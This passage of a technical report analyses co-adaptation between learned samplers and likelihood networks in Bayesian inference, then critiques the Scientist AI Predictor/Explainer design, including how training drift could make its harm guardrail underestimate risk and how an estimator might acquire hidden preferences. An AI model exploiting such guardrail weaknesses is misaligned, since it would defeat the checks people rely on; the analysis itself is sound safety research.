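| Plus consistency loss on all 15 | 1,024 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Simulated pairs only | 40,960 | 0.088 | 0.227 |
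| Plus consistency loss on simulated data | 40,960 | 0.133 | 0.459 |
| Variational autoencoder, known decoder | 40,960 | 0.102 | 0.144 |
| Plus consistency loss on all 15 countries | 40,960 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The best rows are for networks trained on the same 15 countries they were tested on, so they measure how well the loss fits the posterior to data already used in training. The rows for four and eight countries are a better guide to new data, though they include some countries from the training set. The improvement in those rows is smaller, and with four countries it is slight for the noise level.

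The autoencoder used the known likelihood as its decoder, but it trained on simulated data and did much worse than the network that applied the consistency loss to real data. Applying the consistency loss to simulated data, the original method of Schmitt and colleagues, was worse on both measures than using no consistency loss.

The loss also worked on a larger problem, a seven-parameter model of a neuron's voltage. It reduced the error in predicted voltages for almost all of 1,000 test datasets whose parameters came from a shifted distribution. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes the loss for continual learning, in which a network keeps training as new data arrive, partly because the loss needs no labels and little data.

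This training makes the network accurate about the simulator's posterior, which may be wrong about the world. Suppose an epidemic simulator ignores the fact that hospitals report fewer cases at weekends. Its exact posterior will fit the weekly dips with the wrong parameters, and the consistency loss trains the network to reproduce that posterior. Mishra and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method leaves the statistical model unchanged, unlike methods that adjust the model or the data. That is fair if the aim is to find out what a given model implies, but the method does not correct errors in the simulator's likelihood.

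### Real data and a learned likelihood

When the likelihood is learned, real data can take both networks outside the range of their simulated training data. In the model with ten means, an observation centred on 11 has a true posterior centred on 5.5. The prior produces a value that large for a given mean about once in 50 million draws, so the likelihood network has never trained on parameters near the true posterior. It has to extrapolate, and the consistency loss then compares its extrapolation with the posterior network's.

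Mishra and colleagues found that the loss still helped in this setting. Compared with training without it, the estimated posterior had a more accurate mean and was closer overall to the true posterior. However, its standard deviation was now wrong in the opposite direction, and the results were not as good as those with a known likelihood. They also tried a learned likelihood on blurred images of handwritten zeros, with 784 parameters per image. The reconstructions were smoother and closer to the originals, though the researchers judged this by looking at examples.

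Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that the two networks can drift towards a wrong but mutually consistent solution, as the sampler and estimator did for hypotheses A and B. They therefore let the consistency loss change only one network and train the other only on simulated pairs. In a second paper with the same title, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a stop-gradient so that the loss changes only the posterior network.

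The likelihood network's errors still carry over to the posterior network, as the second paper shows with data from 17 people who decided whether strings of letters were words. Without the consistency loss, the estimated probabilities of the data were far from the bridge sampling estimates, whether the likelihood was known or learned. Training with the loss on all 17 people made the estimates almost perfect when the likelihood was known but did not improve them when it was learned. When training used only ten people, the known-likelihood estimates were less accurate for the other seven.

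A learned likelihood can do nearly as well as a known one if it trains on the right parameter values. The first paper compares two models of ten-dimensional data, one with means around −2 and the other with means around 2, on test data centred anywhere from −10 to 10. A likelihood network trained only on the models' own simulations gave large errors when the test data were centred away from −2 and 2. A second network, trained on parameters spread evenly from −10 to 10 and frozen before the posterior network was trained, gave results close to those with the exact likelihood.

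The wider range doesn't bias the likelihood network, because the probability of data given parameters doesn't depend on how often those parameters occur. But the researchers chose the range knowing where the test data would lie, and they acknowledge that this "oracle knowledge" would not be available in a real application.

The same paper has an experiment that closely resembles the A-and-B example, with the two models as the hypotheses. One network, a classifier, estimated the probability of each model given the data. A second, the likelihood network, estimated the probability of the data under each model. When trained on simulations alone, the classifier was the most accurate of the methods tested, and the likelihood network was severely biased for data outside the simulated range. A consistency loss that changed only the classifier pulled it towards the likelihood network's estimates and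 made it worse. When the loss changed only the likelihood network, it improved. Making the two agree helped or hurt depending on which was more accurate to begin with, and the loss doesn't indicate which that is.

On the passenger data, a learned likelihood did well even without the consistency loss, and the loss improved it slightly. Those data were close to what the simulators produced, so the likelihood network did not have to extrapolate far. With a learned likelihood, the loss is therefore most reliable on data close to the simulations, where it is least needed. With a known likelihood, it is reliable over a much wider range of data, but as Kucharský and colleagues point out, classical methods can also fit those models. The network's advantage there is that, once trained, it can analyse a new dataset almost instantly.

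For models with no likelihood formula, Kucharský and colleagues suggest, as future work, retraining the likelihood network in rounds on simulations whose parameters come from the current posterior network. The sampler would then influence the likelihood network's training data, but the simulator would still produce data with the right probabilities at every point the sampler chose. The remaining danger is that the sampler could miss a mode.

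## Scientist AI, from theory generator to Predictor and Explainer

Simulation-based inference starts from a simulator that someone has already written. Scientist AI would have to learn its own simulator, a set of theories about the world in general, while learning to answer questions with it. Bengio and his co-authors proposed one design in 2025 and another in 2026. In both, the component that scores hypotheses also influences which hypotheses it trains on.

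### The 2025 world model and inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides Scientist AI into two components. The *world model* samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability. It learns to approximate the correct probability, the *posterior predictive*, which is the average of all the theories' predictions weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities.

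Each sample from the world model describes part of a causal model by giving some statements, their truth values, and the causal links between them. These samples are synthetic training data for the inference machine, which could in principle train on them alone, although the proposal also allows real data. The proposal uses synthetic data because the rules of a system usually take much less information to describe than the skill of answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. If the leading theories are short, identifying them should take relatively little real data, and after that only computing power limits the inference machine.

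So far, the world model influences the inference machine but not the reverse, so the inference machine learns to reproduce any error in the world model. The proposal acknowledges that even rare errors in a world model can grow when another system trains on its simulations. Its remedy is to keep many theories, weighted by their posteriors, so that no single wrong theory dominates.

But the weights may come from the inference machine. The world model needs the likelihood of the data under each theory. Most theories describe only some aspects of the world, so computing this likelihood requires summing over everything the theory leaves out. In the proposal, the inference machine is expected to estimate the likelihood, so its training would depend on its own estimates.

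Suppose one theory is that a drug blocks an enzyme, a rival theory is that the drug does nothing, and the two have equal priors. Untreated patients recover 30% of the time, and patients whose enzyme is blocked recover 60% of the time. The enzyme theory doesn't include a recovery rate, so the inference machine has to estimate the 60% figure, and it wrongly estimates 10%. Then one treated patient recovers. The correct posterior for the enzyme theory is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two-thirds. With the wrong estimate it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or one quarter.

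The world model now samples the enzyme theory a quarter of the time. When a synthetic patient has a blocked enzyme, the chance of recovery is the inference machine's own estimate of 10%, so training on these patients does not correct its errors. Both components give the next treated patient a 25% chance of recovering, but the correct probability is 50%.

More patients make the error worse. If six of the next ten recover, the correct odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the enzyme theory. The pair's odds are about 800 to 1 against it, because the "no effect" theory's 30% is closer to the observed rate than the pair's 10% for the enzyme theory. Records of patients with measured enzyme levels would correct the 10%, but no amount of synthetic data would.

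The first of the proposal's two defences that might seem to apply here is that the training objective has a unique solution. As with the GFlowNets described earlier, zero loss gives exactly the right posterior if the reward is fixed, but a likelihood that is still being learned allows more than one solution, even when every question is consistent. The proposal discusses a different exception, questions whose conditions contradict one another. Their conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective, and the system should reject them.

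The other defence is against missed modes. The proposal compares the search for good theories to a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggests giving the world model every theory that human scientists have already put forward. This would help with theories that the sampler never draws, but not with the enzyme theory, which was already on the list and lost because of a bad score.

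The proposal expects the inference machine to underestimate some likelihoods and considers this useful. Quantum physics explains molecules, but using its equations to predict how a large molecule behaves takes too much computation, so the inference machine would give the observed data too low a likelihood under quantum physics. The world model would then give more weight to theories from chemistry, which are less accurate in principle but easier to use. This is sensible for choosing a theory to make predictions with, but the weights no longer measure how probable each theory is, because a true theory can lose weight just by being hard to compute with.

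### The 2026 Predictor and Explainer

The design that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 centres on a *Predictor*, written $Q$. It takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y\mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior probability $P_n(y\mid x)$ given a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes a few unobserved statements that might help explain a query. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch.

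The paper describes what training must achieve and gives no algorithm. From its definitions, a typical training step would look like this.

1. Take a record, such as "Author A wrote in 2024 that compound C is toxic".
2. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that bear on it, such as "compound C is toxic" and "Author A tested compound C".
3. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and a draw from that probability decides whether the statement counts as true or false.
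4. The Predictor gives the probability of the record under those truth values.
5. The gradient updates the Predictor's probabilities, including those of the unobserved statements.

To answer a question, the system can repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and average the results. This is slower than querying the Predictor directly but should be more accurate.

In this report's terms, the Explainer and the draws from the Predictor together form the hypothesis sampler, and the Predictor is also the likelihood estimator. The weight route is always open because the same parameters draw the truth values in step 3 and score the record in step 4. The data route is also open because the Explainer decides which unobserved statements the Predictor trains on. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". That is accurate, so only the dataset and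 the training objective could serve as anchors.

### What the dataset fixes

Bengio and colleagues sort the dataset's records into *factual observations* and *communication acts*, a step they call *contextualization*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "The Earth is flat" enters the dataset only as something the Flat Earth Society said. The claim itself is an unobserved statement, and the Predictor estimates whether it is true.

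This anchors the pair better than ordinary text does. A record that somebody made a claim is true even if the claim is false, and neither network can change it. The paper concedes that the sorting will sometimes make mistakes, and recommends data-quality checks and more abstention where those mistakes matter for safety.

The records don't show whether the claims are true, however, so the Predictor might learn only to predict what people say. To prevent this, the paper requires the Explainer to propose the claim itself as a statement whenever a record reports one. For the record in step 1, the Explainer must propose "compound C is toxic", along with any other statements it selects as relevant. Without this rule, the Predictor might never train on factual statements in fields where the dataset has few direct observations.

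The rule guarantees that the statement is present, but not that it keeps its meaning. Suppose half of a group of compounds are toxic. The prevailing opinion about each compound is right 90% of the time, and each of ten sources independently repeats that opinion 90% of the time. Nobody has measured compound C, and nine of the ten sources call it toxic. The correct probability that it is toxic is 0.90, because nine sources are enough to show what the prevailing opinion is, and that opinion is wrong one time in ten.

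The table shows the Predictor's answer if it fits the records as well as the Explainer's choice of statements allows.

| Statements the Explainer proposes | Have many other compounds been measured? | Probability that C is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "C is toxic" | No | All but 1 in 43 million |
| "C is toxic" | Yes | All but 1 in 185,000 |
| "C is toxic" and "people generally believe C is toxic" | No | Undetermined |
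| "C is toxic" and "people generally believe C is toxic" | Yes | 0.90 |

In the top row, the Predictor fits the sources perfectly by treating each as an independent witness who is right 90% of the time. The statement "C is toxic" then behaves exactly like "people generally believe C is toxic". Training doesn't push the Predictor to correct this error in meaning, because the fit can't improve.

With measurements, the Predictor learns that sources are right only 82% of the time. It still treats them as independent, so it counts the same opinion nine times and is almost certain about C, although one in ten such compounds is harmless. The prior, the sources' accuracy and the posterior all obey Bayes' rule, so checking them for consistency would reveal no error. Using the statement about general belief would improve the fit to the records by about 1.1 nats per measured compound, but the Predictor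 can use it only if the Explainer proposes it.

If the Explainer proposes both statements but there are no measurements, the sources depend only on the general belief, and nothing constrains the link between belief and truth. Reaching 0.90 requires both the measurements and the right proposal.

### Whether many contexts fix the meaning

Bengio and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that a statement gets its meaning from all the records it helps to explain. These include paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements, deductions and claims by different authors at different times. The same words name both the unobserved fact and the content of people's claims about it, so a single shared meaning compresses the data best. A statement with a hidden, divergent meaning would fit some records but fail to cohere with the rest, and would need a longer description.

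This is the same idea as identifying a hidden class by observing more features, and it is a good argument where the truth has observable effects that don't depend on opinion. If compound C is toxic, people who handle it will fall ill whatever people believe about it, and their illnesses will appear in hospital records. A Predictor that treated "toxic" as meaning "generally believed toxic" would predict those records badly.

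Paraphrases and translations help much less. Somebody who believes C is toxic will say so in French as well as in English, and will also say nobody should drink it. Those claims are just as consistent if "toxic" means "generally believed toxic". The Predictor can separate the two meanings only from records where the truth differs from general opinion. Such records are probably rarest for people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, which the paper lists among the things nobody can observe directly.

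The paper assumes part of this. Bengio and colleagues expect causal models that contain factual statements to dominate the posterior, because one fact can explain claims in many contexts, while a claim explains only itself. That comparison leaves out shared opinion, which also explains many claims at once and is often their more immediate cause. Bengio and colleagues say developers should test this assumption in any real system, partly by inspecting what the Explainer proposes.

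They also say that when the evidence doesn't settle a meaning, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings and so give a less confident answer. The exact posterior would do this for compound C without measurements, but a trained pair might not. In the top row of the table, the pair's answer is extremely confident because the Explainer never proposed the statement that would have revealed the ambiguity.

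### An objective with only one minimum

The provision that bears most directly on co-adaptation is a requirement on the training objective $J$, a number that measures how far a Predictor is from its target. Bengio and colleagues require that

$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every } Q\neq P_n.$$

The Bayesian posterior must be the only Predictor with zero loss. If the loss of a sequence of Predictors approaches this minimum, their answers to each query must approach the posterior's answers.

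No co-adapted pair can have zero loss under an objective that meets this requirement. The balance residual with a learned likelihood does not meet it, and neither do the self-consistency losses when both networks are learned.

The paper does not give an objective that passes. One is possible in principle, because it could be based on the fixed parts of the formal model. Each causal model is a program that produces the truth values of statements from random noise, and the prior favours short programs. Developers could draw programs from the prior, run them, and train the Predictor on the output, as in simulation-based inference. The likelihood would then come from running the program, so the Predictor couldn't alter it.

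A random short program would almost never produce anything like the real dataset, so the Predictor would get almost no training on data like it. The design therefore needs an Explainer to suggest relevant statements. But the Predictor then supplies the probabilities of those statements and of the records given those statements, so the likelihood is learned again. An objective for this design would have to keep the unique minimum even though the Predictor supplies nearly everything the objective compares.

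The requirement also concerns only the exact minimum, which no real training run reaches. For real runs, the paper assumes convergence, meaning that the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior goes to zero as training continues. The paper then proves that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, because a Predictor that is close to the posterior on nearly all queries can't often be much more confident than the posterior. The result is correct, but it doesn't separately protect against drift, since drift is one way the assumption could fail. Even with an objective that meets the requirement, training could still take a long detour through wrong values, as happened to A and B with the weak data loss.

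### Which queries count, and what they are compared with

A unique minimum is possible only if the objective covers every query. The paper defines $J$ as an average over a fixed distribution of training queries, and requires at least a share $\tau_s$ of that distribution's weight to be on questions about harm. The Explainer can't remove harm queries from this distribution, which restricts the data route, but it can still choose the unobserved statements that the Predictor uses to answer them.

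The Predictor's estimate for each harm query also has to be compared with something. For a record in the dataset, the comparison is with the record itself. A typical harm query is about the probability that a harmful event would occur if the system released a certain answer. The event lies in the future and its posterior probability is unknown, so the loss has to come from how consistent the estimate is with the Predictor's other estimates. Coverage ensures that training includes the query, but not that it provides any outside evidence about it.

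Another requirement partly fills this gap. Every future variable must share a causal mechanism with some past variable, so that predictions about the future reuse what the Predictor learned from past data. This should work well for familiar harms. For a new kind of harm, the choice of which past mechanism counts as the same will depend largely on how the Predictor has learned to interpret the statements.

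Even with correct comparisons, errors on harm queries can be hard to see in the total loss. Suppose 1% of the training weight is spread equally over a million harm queries, and the loss is the squared error in log-odds. If the Predictor underestimates the log-odds of harm by 5 on 10,000 of these queries, it estimates a true risk of 50% as 0.7%. These errors add only 0.0025 to the loss. If the Predictor's typical error on other queries were 0.3, the total loss would be about 0.09, so the 10,000 dangerous errors would raise it by less than 3%.

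Bengio and colleagues anticipate this and don't rely on the loss to detect such errors. They group Predictors with similar losses into bands and argue that dangerous ones are rare within each band. Their main theorem is that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$, where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

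To illustrate the rarity, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say the figures are illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Assuming that errors are independent is unreliable here because the design encourages shared explanations. One unobserved statement is supposed to account for many records, which gives it a stable meaning but also means it can cause many errors. If the Predictor wrongly believes that a certain style of conversation never harms vulnerable people, that belief alone could produce all 10,000 wrong judgments, and its chance might be nearer 1% than $10^{-20{,}000}$. According to an appendix, the paper's estimate of rarity can fail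 if the dangerous errors line up with directions in which the loss barely changes.

The paper also answers the objection that some drift in meaning may remain. It argues that only drift that makes the system underestimate a particular harm across many queries is dangerous, and that nothing in training favours drift in that direction. This is a fair point, since a co-adapted pair might overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, and an overestimate only makes the guardrail more cautious. But the argument addresses worries about hidden goals better than worries about accuracy, because a systematic error can do harm without a goal behind it.

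### A stop-gradient between past and future

The paper suggests one concrete structure for the objective:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D_n)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\,\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big).$$

$Q_{\text{past}}$ stands for the Predictor's beliefs about the dataset and what explains it, $Q_{\text{future}}$ for its predictions about later events, and $\mathrm{sg}$ for a stop-gradient. Training on the data shapes the explanatory beliefs, and the predictions have to follow from those beliefs.

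Suppose the Predictor estimates from the data that compound C is toxic with probability 0.9, and that 70% of exposed workers will fall ill if it is toxic and none if it is not. It should then predict illness for an exposed worker with probability 0.63. If it predicts 0.2 instead, the stop-gradient ensures that training changes only this prediction. Without the stop-gradient, training could also resolve the conflict by lowering the probability that C is toxic.

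Bengio and colleagues introduce the stop-gradient to keep the consequences of predictions from influencing explanations. They say they have not yet analysed whether it satisfies their formal condition that training must treat equally probable futures alike. The stop-gradient blocks one gradient route for co-adaptation but leaves others open. The Explainer's proposals, the Predictor's draws and its likelihoods for the records all belong to $J_{\text{past}}$, so they can still adapt to one another. Both errors in the case of compound C, the mistaken meaning and the double counting, arise entirely within $J_{\text{past}}$. If one network computes both $Q_{\text{past}}$ and $Q_{\text{future}}$, co-adaptation can also occur through the shared weights.

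### Untrusted provers and trusted verifiers

LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, has a general answer to worries about the Explainer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly and the system acts only on what the estimator approves.

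They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a limited but trustworthy *verifier*. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers the factors 83 and 97. Finding factors can be hard, but the verifier only has to multiply these two. Even a dishonest prover cannot offer a pair of factors that makes the verifier accept a false claim.

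The comparison works better than it might seem for a finished Predictor. The Explainer proposes a statement, and the Predictor averages over its being true and false:

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)+Q(\neg z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,\neg z).$$

If the Predictor's probabilities are coherent, this equation holds for every statement $z$, so the Explainer can propose any statement without changing the answer. Unlike an advocate before a jury, the Explainer can't mislead by mentioning only some of the facts, because it doesn't assert that its statements are true.

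The system needs an Explainer because a real Predictor won't be fully coherent. If the Predictor's direct answer were already coherent, averaging over explanations would add nothing. Suppose the question is whether releasing a recipe would lead to harm, and the Predictor's direct answer is 0.30. The table shows two explanations the Explainer might propose.

| Proposed statement | Its probability | Harm if true | Harm if false | Averaged answer |
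|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to hurt somebody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| The user has access to a laboratory | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.078 |

The estimator produces every number in the table, but the answer depends on which statement the generator picks, so it matters how developers train the Explainer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests training a GFlowNet to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Taken literally, that objective would favour the laboratory explanation, because 0.078 is a less uncertain prediction than 0.30. The laboratory explanation might be better, but the lower uncertainty isn't evidence that it is.

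Bengio and colleagues reply that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion must violate some consistency constraint among the probabilities of its statements, and that $J$ penalizes the violation. The mismatch between 0.30 and 0.078 is such a violation, so $J$ would penalize it if training compared the two numbers. But if the Explainer usually proposes the user's intentions, the first row matches the direct answer, so training has nothing to correct and doesn't check the constraint that would have exposed the problem. The objective could avoid this by drawing some of its statements from a fixed distribution, as it does with the queries.

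The comparison with proof systems is weakest during training. A verifier that checks factors by multiplying them doesn't learn multiplication from the prover, but the Predictor learns from the statements that the Explainer proposes. A misleading rationale could then become consistent because the Predictor had changed its probabilities to fit it. The paper presents the gradient that reaches the Predictor through explanations as a benefit, because it forces stated reasoning to contribute to accurate predictions, but the same gradient can also change the standards by which the Predictor judges explanations.

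Fornasiere and colleagues also use the generator to check the estimator. If the estimator somehow acquired hidden preferences, they expect that having to give explicit causal reasons would make these harder to hide. Each component would then check the other, which is reasonable if they are independent, but two components that have trained together for a long time may share the same mistakes.

### Which belief should move

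Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies, and cite earlier work by Oliver Richardson, who co-wrote both Scientist AI papers. Richardson treats a loss function as a measure of inconsistency among probabilistic beliefs. The inconsistency is the smallest total divergence between the beliefs and any single distribution, with each belief weighted by the confidence placed in it.

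In the earlier example with hypotheses A and B, the sampler is at 0.5/0.5 and the estimator's posterior is at 0.8/0.2. With equal confidence in both, the distribution closest to the two is 0.667/0.333, and the inconsistency is 0.105 nats. Joint training with equal steps ended at this same distribution. With ten times as much confidence in the estimator, the closest distribution is 0.779/0.221, where training ended when the sampler's steps were ten times larger. The confidences therefore play the same role as the control values described earlier.

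Observations are the special case in which a record gets unlimited confidence. The record then can't be revised, so its inconsistency with a model becomes the ordinary log-likelihood loss. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls log-likelihood training a natural consequence of making observations, with no preference built into it. This argument is good for beliefs that are compared directly with data.

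It doesn't settle what to do when two of the Predictor's beliefs conflict, as with the recipe. Training could lower the direct answer from 0.30 to 0.078, keep it at 0.30 and raise the probabilities in the laboratory explanation, or move both sides equally in log-odds until they meet at 0.16. All three remove the inconsistency, and the absence of a reward doesn't make any of them more neutral than the others.

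The choice can change whether the system releases an answer. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the release, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the probability of harm is 0.05 if the system withholds the recipe. If the probability on release is 0.30, the increase is 2.1 and the guardrail blocks the recipe. If it is 0.16, the increase is 1.3 and the system releases the recipe. The guardrail is protected against drift that shifts both log-odds by the same amount, but not against this drift.

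The 2026 paper fixes the direction of influence in a few places. Observations stay fixed, no signal flows back from deployed predictions, and the suggested stop-gradient protects explanations from predictions about the future. It doesn't specify how far each belief may move when two explanations disagree, or when an explanation disagrees with a direct answer. Bengio and colleagues expect explained answers to be more accurate, which would be a reason to move the direct answer towards the explained one. That would help if the explanation were better and do harm if it were worse, as Kucharský and colleagues found when they made a classifier and a likelihood network agree.

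### The evidence so far

These questions need experiments, and there is little published evidence on the Explainer and Predictor as a pair. LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activations. None of the three involves training an Explainer with a Predictor. The list omits the 2026 paper, so it may omit other work too.

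LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that some assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing, and leaves the Explainer to later posts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. These evaluations should show whether the Predictor is accurate and the Explainer's proposals are useful, but testing the components separately could miss errors that appear only when they train together.

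The closest existing evidence comes from smaller systems. The 2025 proposal cites GFlowNets that sample causal models from a Bayesian posterior, but notes that researchers have tried this only on specific domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's largest models to generate. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch, because a language model that has learned to imitate people may bring human goals with it. They suggest that a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, could still show whether the method improves safety and reasoning, but the objective would first have to be made concrete.

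## Which separations of data and objectives worked, and how to test for co-adaptation

The cases so far differ in whether the residual's gradient reaches the estimator, what supplies the estimator's training points, and what anchors the sampler and estimator. In three other GFlowNet systems, training the sampler does not change the reward. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) presents DAG-GFlowNet, which uses an exact formula for the likelihood. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) presents its successor, JSP-GFN, which samples the likelihood's parameters instead of training them. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned reward that trains only on outside measurements.

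| System | Does the residual's gradient reach the estimator? | What supplies the estimator's training points? | Anchor | Check against the truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses A and B | Yes | Both hypotheses, every time | None | Exact posterior | Zero residual, every component wrong |
| EB-GFN, Zhang and colleagues | No | Real data and the sampler's draws | Real data | Known Ising couplings | Close at weak couplings |
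| Short-chain energy models, Nijkamp and colleagues | No, but the sampler follows the energy function's slope | Real data and short chains | Real data | Long-run chains | Realistic samples, wrong density |
| Variational autoencoders, Cremer and colleagues | Yes | The encoder's codes for real data | Real data and a fixed prior | Long sampling runs | Decoder's posterior took the encoder's shape |
| GFlowNet-EM, Hu and colleagues | No | The sampler's hypotheses for real data | Real data | Exact sum over parse trees | Close to exact training, with many safeguards |
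| JANA, Radev and colleagues | No | The simulator | The simulator | Bridge sampling | Accurate within the simulator's range |
| Consistency loss with a learned likelihood, Mishra and colleagues | Yes | The simulator, plus the sampler's draws for real data | The simulator | True posterior | Better than no loss, worse than a known likelihood |
| Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues | Yes, though a suggested stop-gradient shields explanations from predictions | The dataset and the Explainer | Fixed dataset | None published | Unknown |
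| DAG-GFlowNet, Deleu and colleagues | No estimator to train | Not applicable | Likelihood formula | Exact posterior on small graphs | Close match |
| JSP-GFN, Deleu and colleagues | No estimator to train | Not applicable | Likelihood formula for given parameters | Exact posterior on small graphs | Close match |
| Sequence design, Jain and colleagues | No | Measured sequences, some of which the sampler proposed | Outside measurements | The measurements | Good on two tasks, failure on a third |

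### A likelihood with a formula

A likelihood can't adapt to the sampler if it has no trainable parameters. The hypotheses in DAG-GFlowNet are *Bayesian networks*, graphs whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The sampler adds arrows one at a time, as in the earlier causal-graph example, and a mask rules out any arrow that would close a loop.

The reward of a graph $G$ is $P(G)\,P(D\mid G)$, where $P(D\mid G)$ is the likelihood of the data $D$ averaged over the graph's parameters, such as the strength of each dependence. This average has an exact formula if the relationships are linear with Gaussian noise, or if the variables are discrete and their parameters have a standard prior. The logarithm of the reward is then a sum with one term per variable, so adding an arrow changes only one term.

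Every partial graph is also a finished hypothesis, so the residual can compare a graph $G$ with the graph $G'$ that has one more arrow:

$$\log\frac{R(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G)}{R(G)\,P_F(G'\mid G)\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G')}.$$

This version doesn't need $Z$. It has no estimator, so all three routes of influence are absent. The sampler can still miss modes because it chooses most of its own training graphs.

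Deleu and colleagues checked the result on 20 random five-variable networks with 100 observations each. For each network, they computed the exact posterior by listing all 29,281 possible graphs. The sampler's probabilities for individual arrows and longer paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

On real data the linear formula itself can be wrong. One test used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 cells, with a reference graph of 17 arrows that biologists had worked out. The sampled graphs needed 22.88 changes on average to match the reference. A graph with no arrows would need only 17, and all six rival methods also did worse than that. Deleu and colleagues caution that the reference may be unrealistic or incomplete, so the linear formula may not be the only cause of the poor results.

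BCD Nets, a variational method, had the lowest distance in that test, 18.14, but its 1,000 samples contained only two distinct graphs. The measure favors samplers that draw few arrows and does not detect missed modes.

A formula for the likelihood exists for only a few kinds of model, and using one makes sampling harder as the dataset grows. Suppose each observation favours a certain arrow by 0.05 nats. With 100 observations the odds for the arrow are about 150 to 1, but with 5,000 they are about $10^{108}$ to 1, and the sampler's network has to reproduce both extreme ratios like this and mild ones. Deleu and colleagues found the loss harder to fit on larger datasets. Scaling down the log-rewards would help training but would change the posterior that the sampler learns.

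The difficulty may explain a result on 5,400 protein measurements, some from cells that researchers had perturbed. Each method's score was the chance that it gave a true arrow a higher probability than an absent one. Exact calculation scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, and a Markov chain scored 0.665.

### Parameters as part of the hypothesis

If a small neural network describes how each protein responds to the others, the average over its weights has no formula. GFlowNet-EM's answer would be to train the weights on the sampler's draws, which opens the data route. JSP-GFN treats the weights $\theta$ as part of the hypothesis. The sampler builds a graph, then draws $\theta$ from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on that graph. The reward is

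$$R(G,\theta)=P(G)\,P(\theta\mid G)\,P(D\mid G,\theta),$$

and every factor is easy to compute once the sampler has chosen $G$ and $\theta$. A neural network still computes the likelihood, but no training step changes its weights to suit the sampler. A proposal with bad weights gets a low reward, and it will get the same low reward the next time.

Deleu and colleagues also place a stop-gradient on the sampled weights $\theta$ inside the loss. Without it, the gradient would flow through the reward back into the sampler, and training could reduce the loss by shifting $\theta$ towards values where the two sides agree. That part of the gradient is zero at the correct solution, so leaving it out does not change that solution.

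On five-variable problems with a known joint posterior, the typical error in JSP-GFN's arrow probabilities was 0.018. VBG, which splits the same posterior between a GFlowNet for the graph and a separate variational distribution for the parameters, had an error of 0.237, about 13 times as large. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the split may not explain the whole gap. The Markov chains did worse still, with arrow probabilities almost uncorrelated with the exact ones. That is odd for a space of only 29,281 graphs, and suggests that the chains had not converged.

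For larger problems, Deleu and colleagues plotted the log-probability of each sampled pair $(G,\theta)$ against its log-reward. The points should lie on a line with slope 1. The slope was close to 1 with 20 variables and 100 observations, but not with all 4,200 measurements from the protein data. The plot is another form of the residual, and they say it supports the sampler only "around the modes it captures".

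The drawback is that the sampler has to produce every parameter. The 20-variable model had 2,220, and a language model has billions. A single Gaussian is also a poor match for the posterior over neural-network weights. The 2,220 parameters imply five hidden units per variable, and those units can be reordered in 120 ways without changing any prediction, so the true posterior has at least 120 modes for each variable. Missing the duplicates doesn't harm predictions, but the posterior may have other modes that matter.

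### A reward that trains on measurements

Often nobody has a formula, but a laboratory can measure individual hypotheses. GFlowNet-AL, Jain and colleagues' method for finding DNA and protein sequences with useful properties, works in rounds.

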